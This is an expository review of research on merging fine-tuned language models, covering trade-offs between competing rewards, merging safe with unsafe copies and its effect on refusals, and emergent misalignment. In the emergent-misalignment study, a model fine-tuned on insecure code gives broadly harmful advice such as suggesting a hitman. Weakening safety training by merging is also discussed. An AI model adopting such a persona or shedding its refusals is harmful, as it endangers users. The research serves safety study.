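Rame and colleagues started from an instruction-following version of the language model LLaMA-7B and trained two LoRA adapters to summarise Reuters news stories in one sentence. Reward models scored one adapter's summaries for completeness and the other's for factual accuracy. These aims compete because each added detail could be wrong. As the mixing weight moved from one adapter to the other, the merged models' scores traced a curve that lay above the straight line between the two adapters' scores. The curve also passed through the score of a model trained jointly on the average of the two rewards. The researchers then measured the area between each method's curve and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. Joint training was slightly ahead on Reuters stories (0.340 against 0.367), and merging was slightly ahead on Reddit posts (1.176 against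 1.186).

They also published the merged models' summaries of one story, about vigilante killings in Malawi. The completeness parent mentioned the killings and the no-go zones that the UN and the US embassy had declared. The accuracy parent wrote only, "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." As the accuracy parent's share rose, the summaries gradually lost detail, and they stopped mentioning the no-go zones once that share passed 0.7. This looks like a compromise within single answers, though the merged models did more than keep some of the parents' details and drop others, since the summaries from 0.5 to 0.9 also mention arrests, which neither parent's summary does. This evidence comes from a single story that the researchers chose.

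The other experiment trained a simulated humanoid to move. The base network's reward was speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared actions, a penalty on violent movement. Rame and colleagues trained a risky copy on speed alone and a cautious copy with the penalty at full strength. The base network trained for 500 million steps, and each copy trained for 100 million more. The merged models again scored above the straight line between the parents, although a model trained jointly with a penalty weight of 0.5 did slightly better than any of them.

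### Ruling out random switching

The straight line matters because it is where a random switcher would land. Suppose parent A scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, written (1, 0), and parent B scores (0, 1). A system that answers each prompt as B would with probability q, and as A would otherwise, has expected rewards of

(1 − q)·(1, 0) + q·(0, 1) = (1 − q, q).

If a system picks one of the two parents at random, its two scores always add up to 1, whatever the odds. With even odds, it scores (0.5, 0.5). If a merged model scores (0.7, 0.7), its scores add up to 1.4, so it must be doing something other than picking a parent at random.

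Rame and colleagues proposed, as a condition for their method to work, that every reward of a merged model should be at least the weighted average of its parents' rewards. Their results met this condition across tasks ranging from summarising to image generation. Although they were not testing for switching, these results also make random switching an unlikely description of the merged models. Results exactly at the weighted average would have left the question open, as the near-linear curves for politeness and formality did.

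Random switching between the parents also can't explain a merged model that scores below the line between their scores. Motyka and colleagues trained copies of a 12-billion-weight Polish language model by three different methods on the same kind of preference data, so the copies differed in how they learned but were meant to value the same things. A stronger model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a human-written one. Most scores of the even merges were close to the parents' mean, but for proactivity, two of the three merges of copies trained by different methods scored about 0.2 below it. Noise may explain some of this gap, because there were only 181 test prompts and one merge of two copies trained by the same method also scored 0.08 below the mean.

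The argument has a loophole, because a model can switch according to the prompt. Suppose the first reward is for fullness and the second for caution, and half the prompts are about history and half about medicine:

| Prompts | Parent A (full answers) | Parent B (cautious answers) |
|---|---|---|
| History | (1.4, 0) | (0, 0.6) |
| Medicine | (0.6, 0) | (0, 1.4) |
| Average | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

A model that answered history prompts as A does and medical prompts as B does would average (0.7, 0.7), well above the line, even though none of its answers would fall between A's and B's. So a score above the line rules out only switching between A and B regardless of the prompt.

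The test also fails when the rewards are exact opposites. For example, one reward might be the probability that a film review is positive and the other the probability that it is negative, with no neutral option. The two then add up to 1 for every review, so no model can score above the line. The test is informative only if some answers can score fairly well on both rewards.

A tester can get around this by scoring the same answers on a different measure. A random switcher's expected score on any measure is the weighted average of its parents' scores. If neither film-review parent ever writes a lukewarm review, a switcher between them won't either, so counting lukewarm reviews would help determine whether the merged model is a switcher when sentiment scores can't.

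Finally, a merged model may score above the line because it is a better model overall. Rame and colleagues merged two image generators trained on different aesthetic rewards. When the second copy had a 10% or 20% share, the merged model scored higher than the first copy on the first copy's own reward. They suspect that averaging also smooths out random variation in training, which helps even when the copies share a goal. That improvement would lift a merged model above the line whether or not it had reconciled the two rewards.

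### How close a merge can come to the best balance

Rame and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, merging can't fall far short of the best possible balance. They assume each reward is a quadratic function of the weights that peaks at the parent trained on it. In the (1, 0) and (0, 1) example, a merged model with weight λ on the second parent scores 1 − λ² on the first reward and 1 − (1 − λ)² on the second, so the midpoint scores (0.75, 0.75). A function of this shape lies above the straight line between any two of its points, so the assumption already implies the result the experiments were testing.

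How much another model could improve on the merge depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' sensitivities to any one weight. If M is 1, merging is optimal. For a user who values both rewards equally, the bound implies that no model could average more than about 0.78 when M is 2, or about 0.92 when M is 10, against the merge's 0.75. The gap exists because each weight has its own best mix. If completeness depends heavily on one weight and accuracy hardly depends on it, that weight should stay close to the completeness parent's value, but a single mixing coefficient moves every weight by the same proportion.

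*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general bound for a case with a sharper conflict. Engineers test self-driving software in simulated traffic where another car behaves dangerously, but they learn little if that car behaves absurdly. Nie and colleagues took a network that predicts vehicle movements and fine-tuned one copy to cause crashes and another to drive realistically. They trained each copy on both aims, with a weight of β, between 0.5 and 1, on its own aim and 1 − β on the other.

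Their theorem assumes that, near the parents, each reward is smooth and curves downward in every direction, and that each parent is the best possible model for its own training reward. Then, for any preference between the two aims, the best merge falls short of the best possible model by at most

C · (distance between the parents' weights)²,

where C depends on the preference, on β and on the shape of the rewards. In a simplified quadratic case, merging is exactly optimal for every preference between 1 − β and β, so β = 0.9 would cover preferences from 0.1 to 0.9. The bound is useful only if the parents stay close together. Nie and colleagues expect them to, since both started from the same network, and the angle between the two deltas was less than 90 degrees.

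They tested the method on real traffic scenes from Waymo, at three settings of the adversarial weight. Either the threatened car replayed its recorded path or a trained driving policy controlled it:

| Adversarial weight | Crashes caused, recorded path | Realism penalty | Crashes caused, trained driver | Realism penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.26% | 0.332 | 11.20% | 0.332 |
| 0.5 | 50.41% | 0.483 | 13.66% | 0.496 |
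| 1 | 76.15% | 1.429 | 28.42% | 1.468 |

Against the recorded path, a random switcher would have to pick the aggressive copy 57% of the time to cause as many crashes as the middle model. Its realism penalty would then be 0.96, about twice the middle model's. Against the trained driver, a switcher that picked the aggressive copy 14% of the time would have the same crash rate as the middle model and nearly the same realism penalty (0.49 versus 0.50). So although the middle model's driving was about equally realistic in both tests, it did much better than random switching in the first and about the same in the second.

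Two details weaken even the favourable result. Nie and colleagues present these settings as a demonstration of steering without retraining, but they describe them in the table's caption as separately trained, so the middle row may not be a merge. Their system also generates several candidate paths and keeps the one that best fits the user's preference, and a random switcher that did the same could rise above the line. They describe the merged models' rewards as "strictly above" the line in one passage and as closely tracking or exceeding it in another.

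They found that averaging weights gave a better balance than averaging the copies' scores or their predicted paths. In an image-captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues instead found that averaging the two copies' predictions beat averaging their weights, but took twice as much compute to run.

### When joint training does better

Merging and joint training performed similarly in the summarising and walking experiments. Joint training had a clearer advantage when Rame and colleagues used rewards that were less alike. In captioning, it beat merging when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a measure of caption quality. The copy trained on METEOR did worse on all the other rewards. In image generation, merging fell behind when the researchers added a third reward, for avoiding unsafe content, to the two aesthetic ones. The safety detector tended to score lower-quality images as safer, so this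 reward conflicted with the other two. Rame and colleagues accept that merging will probably do worse with fully antagonistic rewards, because the copies will end up further apart and their sensitivities to each weight will differ more. They suggest training jointly on all the rewards first and specialising the copies afterwards.

Sometimes neither joint training nor averaging improves on the base model. In one experiment, three copies of another network were trained to locate objects in pictures, one each for small, medium and large objects. An even average of the three copies was about as accurate as the base model, and so was a network trained jointly on all three sizes. This looks like the cancellation described earlier, though similar accuracy doesn't prove that the merged model makes the same mistakes as the base model.

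Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, made the most direct comparison for chat models. Developers commonly want a chat model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can clash. Yang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Training Mistral-7B for honesty raised its honesty score by 4.9% and cut its harmlessness score by 5.2%. Training it for harmlessness raised harmlessness by 1.5% and cut honesty by 5.1%. They then merged five copies, each trained on data for one or two of the aims, and compared the results with single models trained on a mixture of all the data. The figures below are the average percentage gain over the base model across the three aims:

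| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, data mixed by rules of thumb | 3.85 | 0.18 |
| One model, best data mixture | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Plain weight average | 7.39 | 0.04 |
| Rewarded soup | 9.60 | −0.16 |
| TIES | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Yang and colleagues' own merge rule | 14.97 | 3.36 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging works better than mixing the training data, but this holds only for the more elaborate merging rules. Neither plain averaging nor rewarded soup beat the best data mixture on either model. Yang and colleagues' own rule splits each layer's delta into its main directions, makes the directions from different parents perpendicular, and chooses for each layer how many directions to keep and how much weight to give each parent.

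The harmlessness score averages a safety test with OR-Bench, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses acceptable requests. On Llama, their rule raised the OR-Bench score from 26.97 to 69.27, while the safety score fell from 91.16 to 89.92. The 34.7% rise in harmlessness accounts for more than three quarters of the overall gain, and all of it comes from fewer needless refusals. This is a real improvement, but it hardly reconciles helpfulness with safety.

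Llama's honesty scores offer some evidence against random switching. The plain average scored 57.78 and the best of its five parents scored 56.00, whereas switching randomly among the parents would not be expected to beat the best one. But the margin is under two points on one benchmark, and the merged Mistral models' honesty scores were well within their parents' range.

### Choosing more than one mixing weight

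Each of the network's weights has its own best mix, so using several mixing weights should give better trade-offs. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, with models specialised in following instructions, mathematics and, in some merges, code. They divided the network's layers into four blocks, each with its own mixing weight, and searched for good settings by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to pick the next merge to try. They scored each set of merges by the area of score combinations that the set matches or beats, or the volume when there are three skills, so larger is better.

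With guided search, block-by-block mixing beat a single mixing weight in all four comparisons on test questions the search had not used. The largest gain came from merging three Llama models, where the score rose from 0.0430 to 0.0634. Guided search also beat random trials in 11 of 12 comparisons. It made almost no difference for a two-model merge with one mixing weight, but it helped more elaborate merges much more. Merging the three Llama models with TIES scored 0.0429 with guided search and 0.0055 with random trials.

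These were skills rather than opposed values, and skills don't always compete. In one illustrative Qwen run, some merged models beat both parents at both instructions and mathematics, but a trade-off remained in the Llama run shown alongside it. Finding a range of balances also takes computation. The search used at least 100 evaluations for each set of merges, and each evaluation required building a merged model and running it on benchmarks.

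### What a reward score leaves out

A reward measures how well an answer satisfies a stated preference, and the trade-off curves average it over many answers. As with an average trait score, a high average on both rewards is weak evidence about individual answers. A model could score high on both completeness and caution by giving risky advice in full and then adding a stern warning, if each reward model responds to the part it was trained to favor.

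A high score also does not show that the model holds a settled middle position, which should persist when a user rewords the request, pushes back, or approaches the subject differently. A model could average high scores on both rewards and still answer one wording of a medical question fully and another guardedly. To check for this, a tester would have to ask the same question in many forms and compare the answers with one another, as well as scoring them.

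## When a safe copy is merged with an unsafe one, which prevails?

A summary can fall anywhere between full and cautious, but most answers to a dangerous request either help or refuse. Merging a copy that refuses with one that helps is therefore a harder test of whether averaging can produce a compromise. Such conflicts also arise unintentionally, because specialist models for medicine or mathematics often answer requests that general chat models refuse. People merge the two kinds to get the specialist's skill and the chat model's restraint.

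Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) believed they were the first to measure how merging a safe model with an unsafe one affects safety. The subtitle of their paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, fits their results well for one pair of models and poorly for the other.

### Two pairs with different results

One pair was the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct and the science and mathematics specialist MAmmoTH-2. The other was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the biomedical specialist OpenBioLLM. Hammoud and colleagues gave every model 1,733 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public test set. Each model answered each prompt once, always choosing the most likely next word, and Llama Guard 2, a classifier made by Meta, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The safety score is the percentage of answers labelled safe.

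They measured the specialist's delta from the chat model, so a two-model merge starts at the safer parent, S, and moves some way toward the specialist, E:

M = S + s·(E − S).

With only one delta, there are no sign conflicts, so TIES only trims the changes and scales them. They also used DARE followed by TIES, and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. They chose the scale s and the other settings in three ways. The first was to try a grid of values and keep the merge with the best specialist skill. The second was an automated search on specialist questions, and the third was the same search with safety questions added.

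| Safety score (%) | Mistral and MAmmoTH | Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Safer parent | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Less safe parent | 64.8 | 48.3 |
| Halfway between the parents | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| Grid: TIES / DARE with TIES / SLERP | 72.7 / 72.9 / 75.1 | 89.3 / 89.3 / 82.3 |
| Search on specialist questions | 61.6 / 60.6 / 71.9 | 79.8 / 80.1 / 86.0 |
| Search with safety questions added | 78.1 / 78.3 / 77.6 | 96.0 / 96.1 / 90.7 |

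Without safety questions, every Mistral merge scored closer to the less safe parent or below it, while every Llama merge scored closer to the safer one. The slogan is still partly right for Llama, since a fall from 97.9 to 89.3 means about five times as many unsafe answers. But the merged model was still much safer than OpenBioLLM, which gave unsafe answers to more than half the prompts.

We can't tell from these scores whether either parent dominated, because Hammoud and colleagues don't report the final shares. The shares probably mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced the synthetic questions about biology in the search with real ones, still without any safety questions, the safety score of the TIES merge of the Llama pair rose from 79.8 to 89.7.

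Two of the Mistral merges were less safe than both parents, but merging may not have created new harmful behaviour. Mistral gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of the prompts and MAmmoTH to 35.2%, so a model that failed wherever either parent failed could have failed on up to 43.7%. The worst merge failed on 39.4%. Comparing the three models' answers prompt by prompt would show whether the merge failed only where a parent did, but the public data include just the totals.

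The search on specialist questions did worse with three parents. When Hammoud and colleagues added WizardMath, a mathematics specialist with a safety score of 80.0, the search produced merges that scored 49.1 and 48.3, about 16 points below the least safe parent. The three-model merges chosen from the grid scored 76.5 and 72.8, no worse than the two-model ones. They also tested a public merge of seven Mistral-type models. The merge, which users had downloaded more than 3,000 times, scored 53.0, while its parents averaged 77.5 and ranged from 61.8 to 93.0.

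Overshooting might explain the lowest three-model scores. As with the five personality deltas, changes that the parents share add up. If both specialists had moved away from the chat model's refusal training in the same way, adding both deltas at full strength would move the merged model twice as far.

### Choosing the mixing weights with safety data

To keep the merged model safe, Hammoud and colleagues treat refusal as one more skill that the merge has to preserve. They had an uncensored language model write harmful questions, then put each question to all the parent models. They used Llama Guard 2 to identify the refusals and kept one at random for each question, discarding questions that no parent refused. Each specialist model also wrote and answered questions in its own field. This gave 1,000 examples of each kind.

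An evolutionary search then drew several sets of mixing weights at random, built a merge from each, and measured how well each merge predicted the stored answers. The next round drew new weights near the best ones. The search minimised the loss on the refusals plus 0.3 times the loss on the specialist answers. One search took about 45 minutes on four data-centre GPUs.

For Llama and OpenBioLLM, adding the safety examples raised the DARE-with-TIES merge's safety score from 80.1 to 96.1, while its accuracy on biomedical tests stayed at 73.8, higher than either parent's. For Mistral and MAmmoTH, the best merge's safety score rose from 60.6 to 78.3, still 13 points below Mistral's and almost exactly halfway between the parents' scores. The search can find a better balance among the available merges, but it can't produce a safe merge if none of them is safe. Hammoud and colleagues say that at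 least one parent must be well aligned to begin with.

### Repairing a copy that harmless training made careless

Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary data, such as medical questions and answers, can weaken its refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tried to repair such copies by averaging them with the chat model they came from. In this kind of merge, the safe parent is also the base model, so its own delta is zero and the formula reduces to

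M = W + λa,

where W is the chat model, a is the delta from the task training, and λ is the tuned copy's share. The merge weakens the task training without adding anything to oppose it.

Researchers in one study tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four tasks, three times each, and used a classifier to count unsafe answers to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. They chose the merging weight λ based on task performance, and the best values were around 0.5 to 0.6.

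| Task | Skill: original / tuned / merged | Unsafe answers (%): original / tuned / merged |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.52 / 0.57 / 0.57 | 1.22 / 38.85 / 4.06 |
| Reasoning | 0.61 / 0.68 / 0.69 | 1.22 / 14.80 / 6.38 |
| Writing code | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.75 | 1.22 / 11.67 / 4.27 |
| Using software tools | 0.93 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 1.22 / 3.45 / 2.44 |

The merged models kept all the skill that tuning had added, but only part of the harm. If harm grew in proportion to λ, they would have kept 50% to 60% of the added unsafe answers. Instead, they kept 8% for medical advice, 29% for code and 38% for reasoning. They kept 55% for tool use, where there was little harm to remove. The skill gains are less certain than the safety gains, because the medical and tool scores measure similarity to a reference answer and moved by only 0.05 and 0.03.

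The merge rule seemed to matter. On the medical task, SLERP left 24.27% of answers unsafe and DARE left 23.41%, compared with 4.06% for plain averaging. The SLERP figure is surprising because its arc nearly coincides with the straight line of plain averaging when two networks are this close together. Farn and colleagues picked λ separately for each rule, which may explain part of the gap, but they also report that unsafe answers rose more slowly with λ under plain averaging.

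On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the merged copy was safer than both parents. It gave unsafe answers to 1.92% of the HEx-PHI requests, compared with 5.85% for the original and 9.79% for the medically tuned copy. Picking one parent at random for each request would, on average, give a rate between theirs, but a model that failed only where both parents failed could be safer than either. The opposite may have happened in the Mistral merges.

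Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, argued that averaging every layer throws away useful task training, and merged only the layers that had drifted from safety. Their method needs a safe copy, which they made by tuning the same chat model on up to 2,500 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. It then works layer by layer on the LoRA adapters:

1. Subtract the original pretrained model's weights from the chat model's. The difference stands for the direction of safety training in that layer.
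2. Project the task adapter's change onto that direction, and compute the cosine similarity between the change and its projection.
3. If the cosine is below a threshold, usually about 0.7, replace the change with a weighted average of the task adapter's and the safe adapter's. Otherwise leave it alone.

They tuned four chat models on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and counted unsafe answers to another set of harmful requests, DirectHarm:

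| Model | Maths accuracy (%): original / tuned / merged | Unsafe answers (%): original / tuned / merged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.67 / 27.37 / 26.96 | 5.0 / 27.8 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.80 / 78.24 / 78.50 | 11.3 / 28.3 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.38 / 70.13 / 72.90 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.60 / 77.00 / 78.40 | 14.2 / 22.1 / 10.1 |

The safe copy largely determined how safe the merged model was, despite its small share. For Llama 3.1, the merge changed 29 of 64 adapted layers and gave the safe copy a 20% weight in those. The merged model gave unsafe answers 8.8% of the time, almost nine tenths of the way from the mathematics copy's rate to the 6.3% of the safest copy trained. This is less surprising given that the safe copy had extra training on exactly this kind of request, while the mathematics copy had only the chat model's original safety training, which the mathematics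 tuning had weakened.

TIES gave a different result in most of these merges. On the Llama 2 copy tuned for biomedical questions, it cut unsafe answers to 4.3%, but accuracy fell from 72.6% to 55.2%, the same as the original chat model's. On the Llama 3.1 mathematics copy, both accuracy and the rate of unsafe answers returned to near the original model's levels. The merge seems to have cancelled the effects of both the mathematics training and the extra safety training. Djuhera and colleagues leave the cause for future work.

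They also report that selective merging beat Farn and colleagues' approach of averaging all the weights with the chat model's. The comparison may not be fair, because the formula they give for that baseline adds half of the chat model's weights to the tuned model, whereas Farn and colleagues take a weighted average.

### Parents that never had safety training

A specialist can also be unsafe because its makers never taught it to refuse. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, took versions of the pretrained Llama-3-8B that had gone through further training on medicine or finance, and merged them with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, MergeAlign, adds both deltas to the pretrained model at full strength:

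M = W + d + a,

where d comes from the specialist training and a from the instruction and safety training. They tested safety on 659 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers.

| | Medicine: skill | Medicine: safe answers | Finance: skill | Finance: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 51.59 | 22.61 | 68.91 | 22.61 |
| Specialist | 61.37 | 29.74 | 74.47 | 52.95 |
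| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.07 | 98.78 | 70.84 | 98.78 |
| MergeAlign | 61.33 | 98.33 | 74.07 | 97.87 |

The merge kept nearly all of the skill and nearly all of the safety. Adding the two deltas also worked better than averaging the two models with SLERP, which gave 92.26% safe answers for medicine. The pretrained model was even less safe than the specialists, so the medical and financial training had not taught them to comply with harmful requests. They lacked the training to refuse, which the merge supplied, so in a sense the parents did not conflict.

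The method damaged both the safety and the mathematical skill of a Qwen mathematics specialist, although it made a coding specialist safer with little loss of skill. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

The simplest unsafe parent is the pretrained model. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their pretrained versions, which corrected much of the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. To see how merging affected safety, they varied the instruct model's share from 0.1 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They measured toxicity with ToxiGen, a set of subtly hateful and harmless statements, and hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of questions on which a higher score means the model knows more.

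| Instruct model's share | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ToxiGen safety | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.3 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Gemma, WMDP accuracy | 56.2 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen, ToxiGen safety | 60.3 | 58.0 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 82.8 |
| Qwen, WMDP accuracy | 60.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 58.4 |

Hazardous knowledge hardly changed, which is unsurprising because both parents had it. The ToxiGen scores fell sharply. Giving the pretrained model a 10% share of the merge eliminated Qwen's entire advantage over its pretrained version and about two thirds of Gemma's. If the scores had fallen in proportion to that share, both would have stayed above 80.

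The researchers argue that such merges add no new risk because they are at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. Their figures don't fully support this. Qwen's merges scored up to 2.5 points lower than the pretrained model on ToxiGen and up to 1.7 points higher on WMDP. More important, a pretrained model is poor at following instructions. At a share of 0.9, Gemma's SLERP merge scored 76.2 on an instruction-following test, against 77.1 for the instruct model and 19.4 for the pretrained one. A model that follows instructions that well but has lost part of its safety training is more useful to someone with bad intentions than the pretrained model.

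### Making safety a constraint on the merge

Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, built safety into the merge rule itself. Their method, AlignMerge, starts from an instruct model and looks for a change to its weights that keeps three costs low:

- The distance from the specialists, counting a change as larger if the model's outputs are more sensitive to it.
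- Movement along the directions in weight space that most affect the model's answers to safety prompts.
- Any fall in a safety score below a set fraction of the instruct model's. The score measures how cleanly the network's internal signals separate safe prompts from unsafe ones.

On Llama 3 8B, Roy and colleagues merged an instruct model, a copy with extra safety training and two specialists. The instruct model gave toxic outputs 18.4% of the time, the safety copy 6.1%, and the specialists 25.8% and 24.1%. Merging with AlignMerge gave a rate of 8.3%, TIES 17.6%, and plain averaging 22.7%, which is noticeably worse than the parents' average of 18.6%. They also read transcripts of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and found that ordinary merges tended to behave like the most permissive specialist. This finding supports "one bad model spoils the bunch" better than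 the Llama results behind the slogan do, though Roy and colleagues don't quantify it.

AlignMerge scored about a point below the better specialist on skill, with 82.0 against 83.1 on following instructions, 79.6 against 80.3 on reasoning, and 81.5 against 82.2 on helpfulness. The abstract's claim that it matches or exceeds the best specialist is therefore too strong. Some of the gain in safety may also come simply from giving better-aligned parents larger shares, and no experiment separates the effect of those shares from that of the safety terms.

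Its advantage over earlier safety methods is harder to judge, because Roy and colleagues may not have tested those methods as published. They credit MergeAlign to Hammoud and colleagues and describe it as tuning mixing weights on synthetic safety data. That is Hammoud and colleagues' method, but Thakkar and colleagues gave the name MergeAlign to a different one. Roy and colleagues also describe SafeMERGE as replacing whole layers, when it blends them.

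### Is refusal gradual or all-or-nothing?

As the mixing weight changes, the response to a single prompt can switch abruptly from refusal to help, because an answer is usually one or the other and the classifiers in these studies allow only two labels. But the percentage of refusals over many prompts can change smoothly if different prompts switch at different weights.

The approximation that averaging weights resembles averaging next-word scores gives a rough prediction of how that percentage should change. Suppose that the first word of an answer settles whether the model refuses. Averaging the scores averages the logarithms of the odds of refusing:

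log odds(M) = (1 − λ)·log odds(A) + λ·log odds(B).

If the safe parent refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and a careless parent refuses it half the time, their odds of refusing are 999 to 1 and 1 to 1. An even merge has odds of √999, or about 32 to 1, so it refuses 97% of the time, whereas picking one of the parents at random for each request would give 75%. If the other parent had learned to comply 999 times in 1,000, the merged model would refuse half the time. On this account, the more certain parent prevails, which favors the safe parent when the other has only become careless.

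The formula should apply to each prompt separately, but applying it to average rates gives a crude check. The two predictions in this table assume equal shares:

| Safe answers (%) | Safer parent | Other parent | Random switching | Averaged log odds | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and its medically tuned copy (Farn and colleagues) | 98.8 | 61.2 | 80.0 | 91.9 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM, TIES (Hammoud and colleagues) | 97.9 | 48.3 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 89.3 |
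| Mistral and MAmmoTH, TIES (Hammoud and colleagues) | 91.5 | 64.8 | 78.2 | 81.7 | 72.7 |

The prediction is much closer to the results than random switching is for the two merges with Llama 3, whose chat model refuses almost all harmful requests. It fails for Mistral, which refused fewer of them before merging. The unknown shares in the last two rows could account for some of this difference, so the pattern is only suggestive.

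Thakkar and colleagues used SLERP to merge Llama-3-8B-Instruct with specialist models in known shares. In the medical merge, 79.4% of answers were safe when the instruct model's share was 30%, and 88.5% were safe when it was 70%. They don't name the benchmark, but another figure in the same set matches their test of 659 provocative prompts, on which the medical specialist alone scored 29.7%. Most of the gain in safety therefore came with the instruct model's first 30%. In the finance merge, the same increase in share raised the score only from 76.2% to 77.0%.

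This is the opposite of what happened in the ToxiGen sweep, where a 10% share for the pretrained model removed most or all of the instruct model's advantage. But the two tests measure different things. Thakkar and colleagues counted unsafe answers to provocative requests, while ToxiGen is a dataset for detecting hate speech and doesn't test refusal. Gemma's score barely moved from 43.2 for shares up to 0.5, which might mean those models gave the same verdict on nearly every statement. A sudden fall in such a score needn't mean that refusals would vanish as suddenly.

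A tester could settle this for refusal by giving the same harmful prompts to merges at many mixing weights and recording the weight at which each prompt flips between refusal and compliance. If nearly all the prompts flipped at about the same weight, refusal would change across the whole model at once. If the flips were spread out, the smooth change in the average refusal rate would come from individual prompts flipping at different weights. Repeating each prompt would show whether the model gives inconsistent answers near the flipping point, and human readers could look for partial compliance that a two-way label misses, such as a warning followed by partial instructions. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would show whether a merge that seems safe has merely become quicker to refuse.

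None of these studies averaged a safe copy with one deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests. Farn and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues used copies trained on harmless task data, Thakkar and colleagues used specialists without safety training, and Hammoud and colleagues used public specialists whose history they don't trace. Djuhera and colleagues did train harmful copies, but only to test a rival method that subtracts them. The results therefore show that a firmly safe copy often prevails over one that became unsafe by accident or never had safety training. A copy trained just as firmly to comply with harmful requests would be harder to override, and the log-odds calculation gives no reason to expect the safe copy to prevail.

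## Does a broad harmful disposition survive if only one parent has it?

A model can pass a refusal test, which checks how it handles plainly dangerous requests, and still give harmful answers to ordinary questions. Developers can create such a model by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The copy then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers unrelated to code, such as advising a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. On a set of selected open-ended questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They found it in about 50% of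 answers from a copy of the newer GPT-4.1 and almost none from weaker models.

The comparison copies show that broad misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. Copies trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but lacked the broad misalignment, while the insecure-code copies typically still refused explicit harmful requests. Copies trained on the same insecure code also stayed well behaved elsewhere if the user in each example had asked for the flaws, such as for a security class.

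Training on insecure code is an awkward way to produce the effect, because many of the resulting answers are garbled or contain code. So in 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports instead. Their copies gave coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 67% in earlier work, and a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause the effect. Researchers have since used these adapters widely and usually score them the same way. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence.

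### A persona already in the base model

Training a model on bad medical advice can change how it answers someone who is bored. The leading explanation is that a model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on bad advice strengthens a reckless or malicious one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after harmful training and found that the training had amplified internal features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features in a well-behaved model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the web documents most closely linked to these features included many stories about villains.

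Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona before any harmful training. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same text twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was careful, so any difference in the network's internal signals reflected how the model represented the speaker. These differences lay along largely the same few directions for texts from four domains, including code and sport, with an overlap of 0.513 compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

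Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing those directions from its internal signals at every step. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the untouched model raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. This evidence is limited because Nadaf studied only one model, and because the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have taken away the ability to play any bad adviser.

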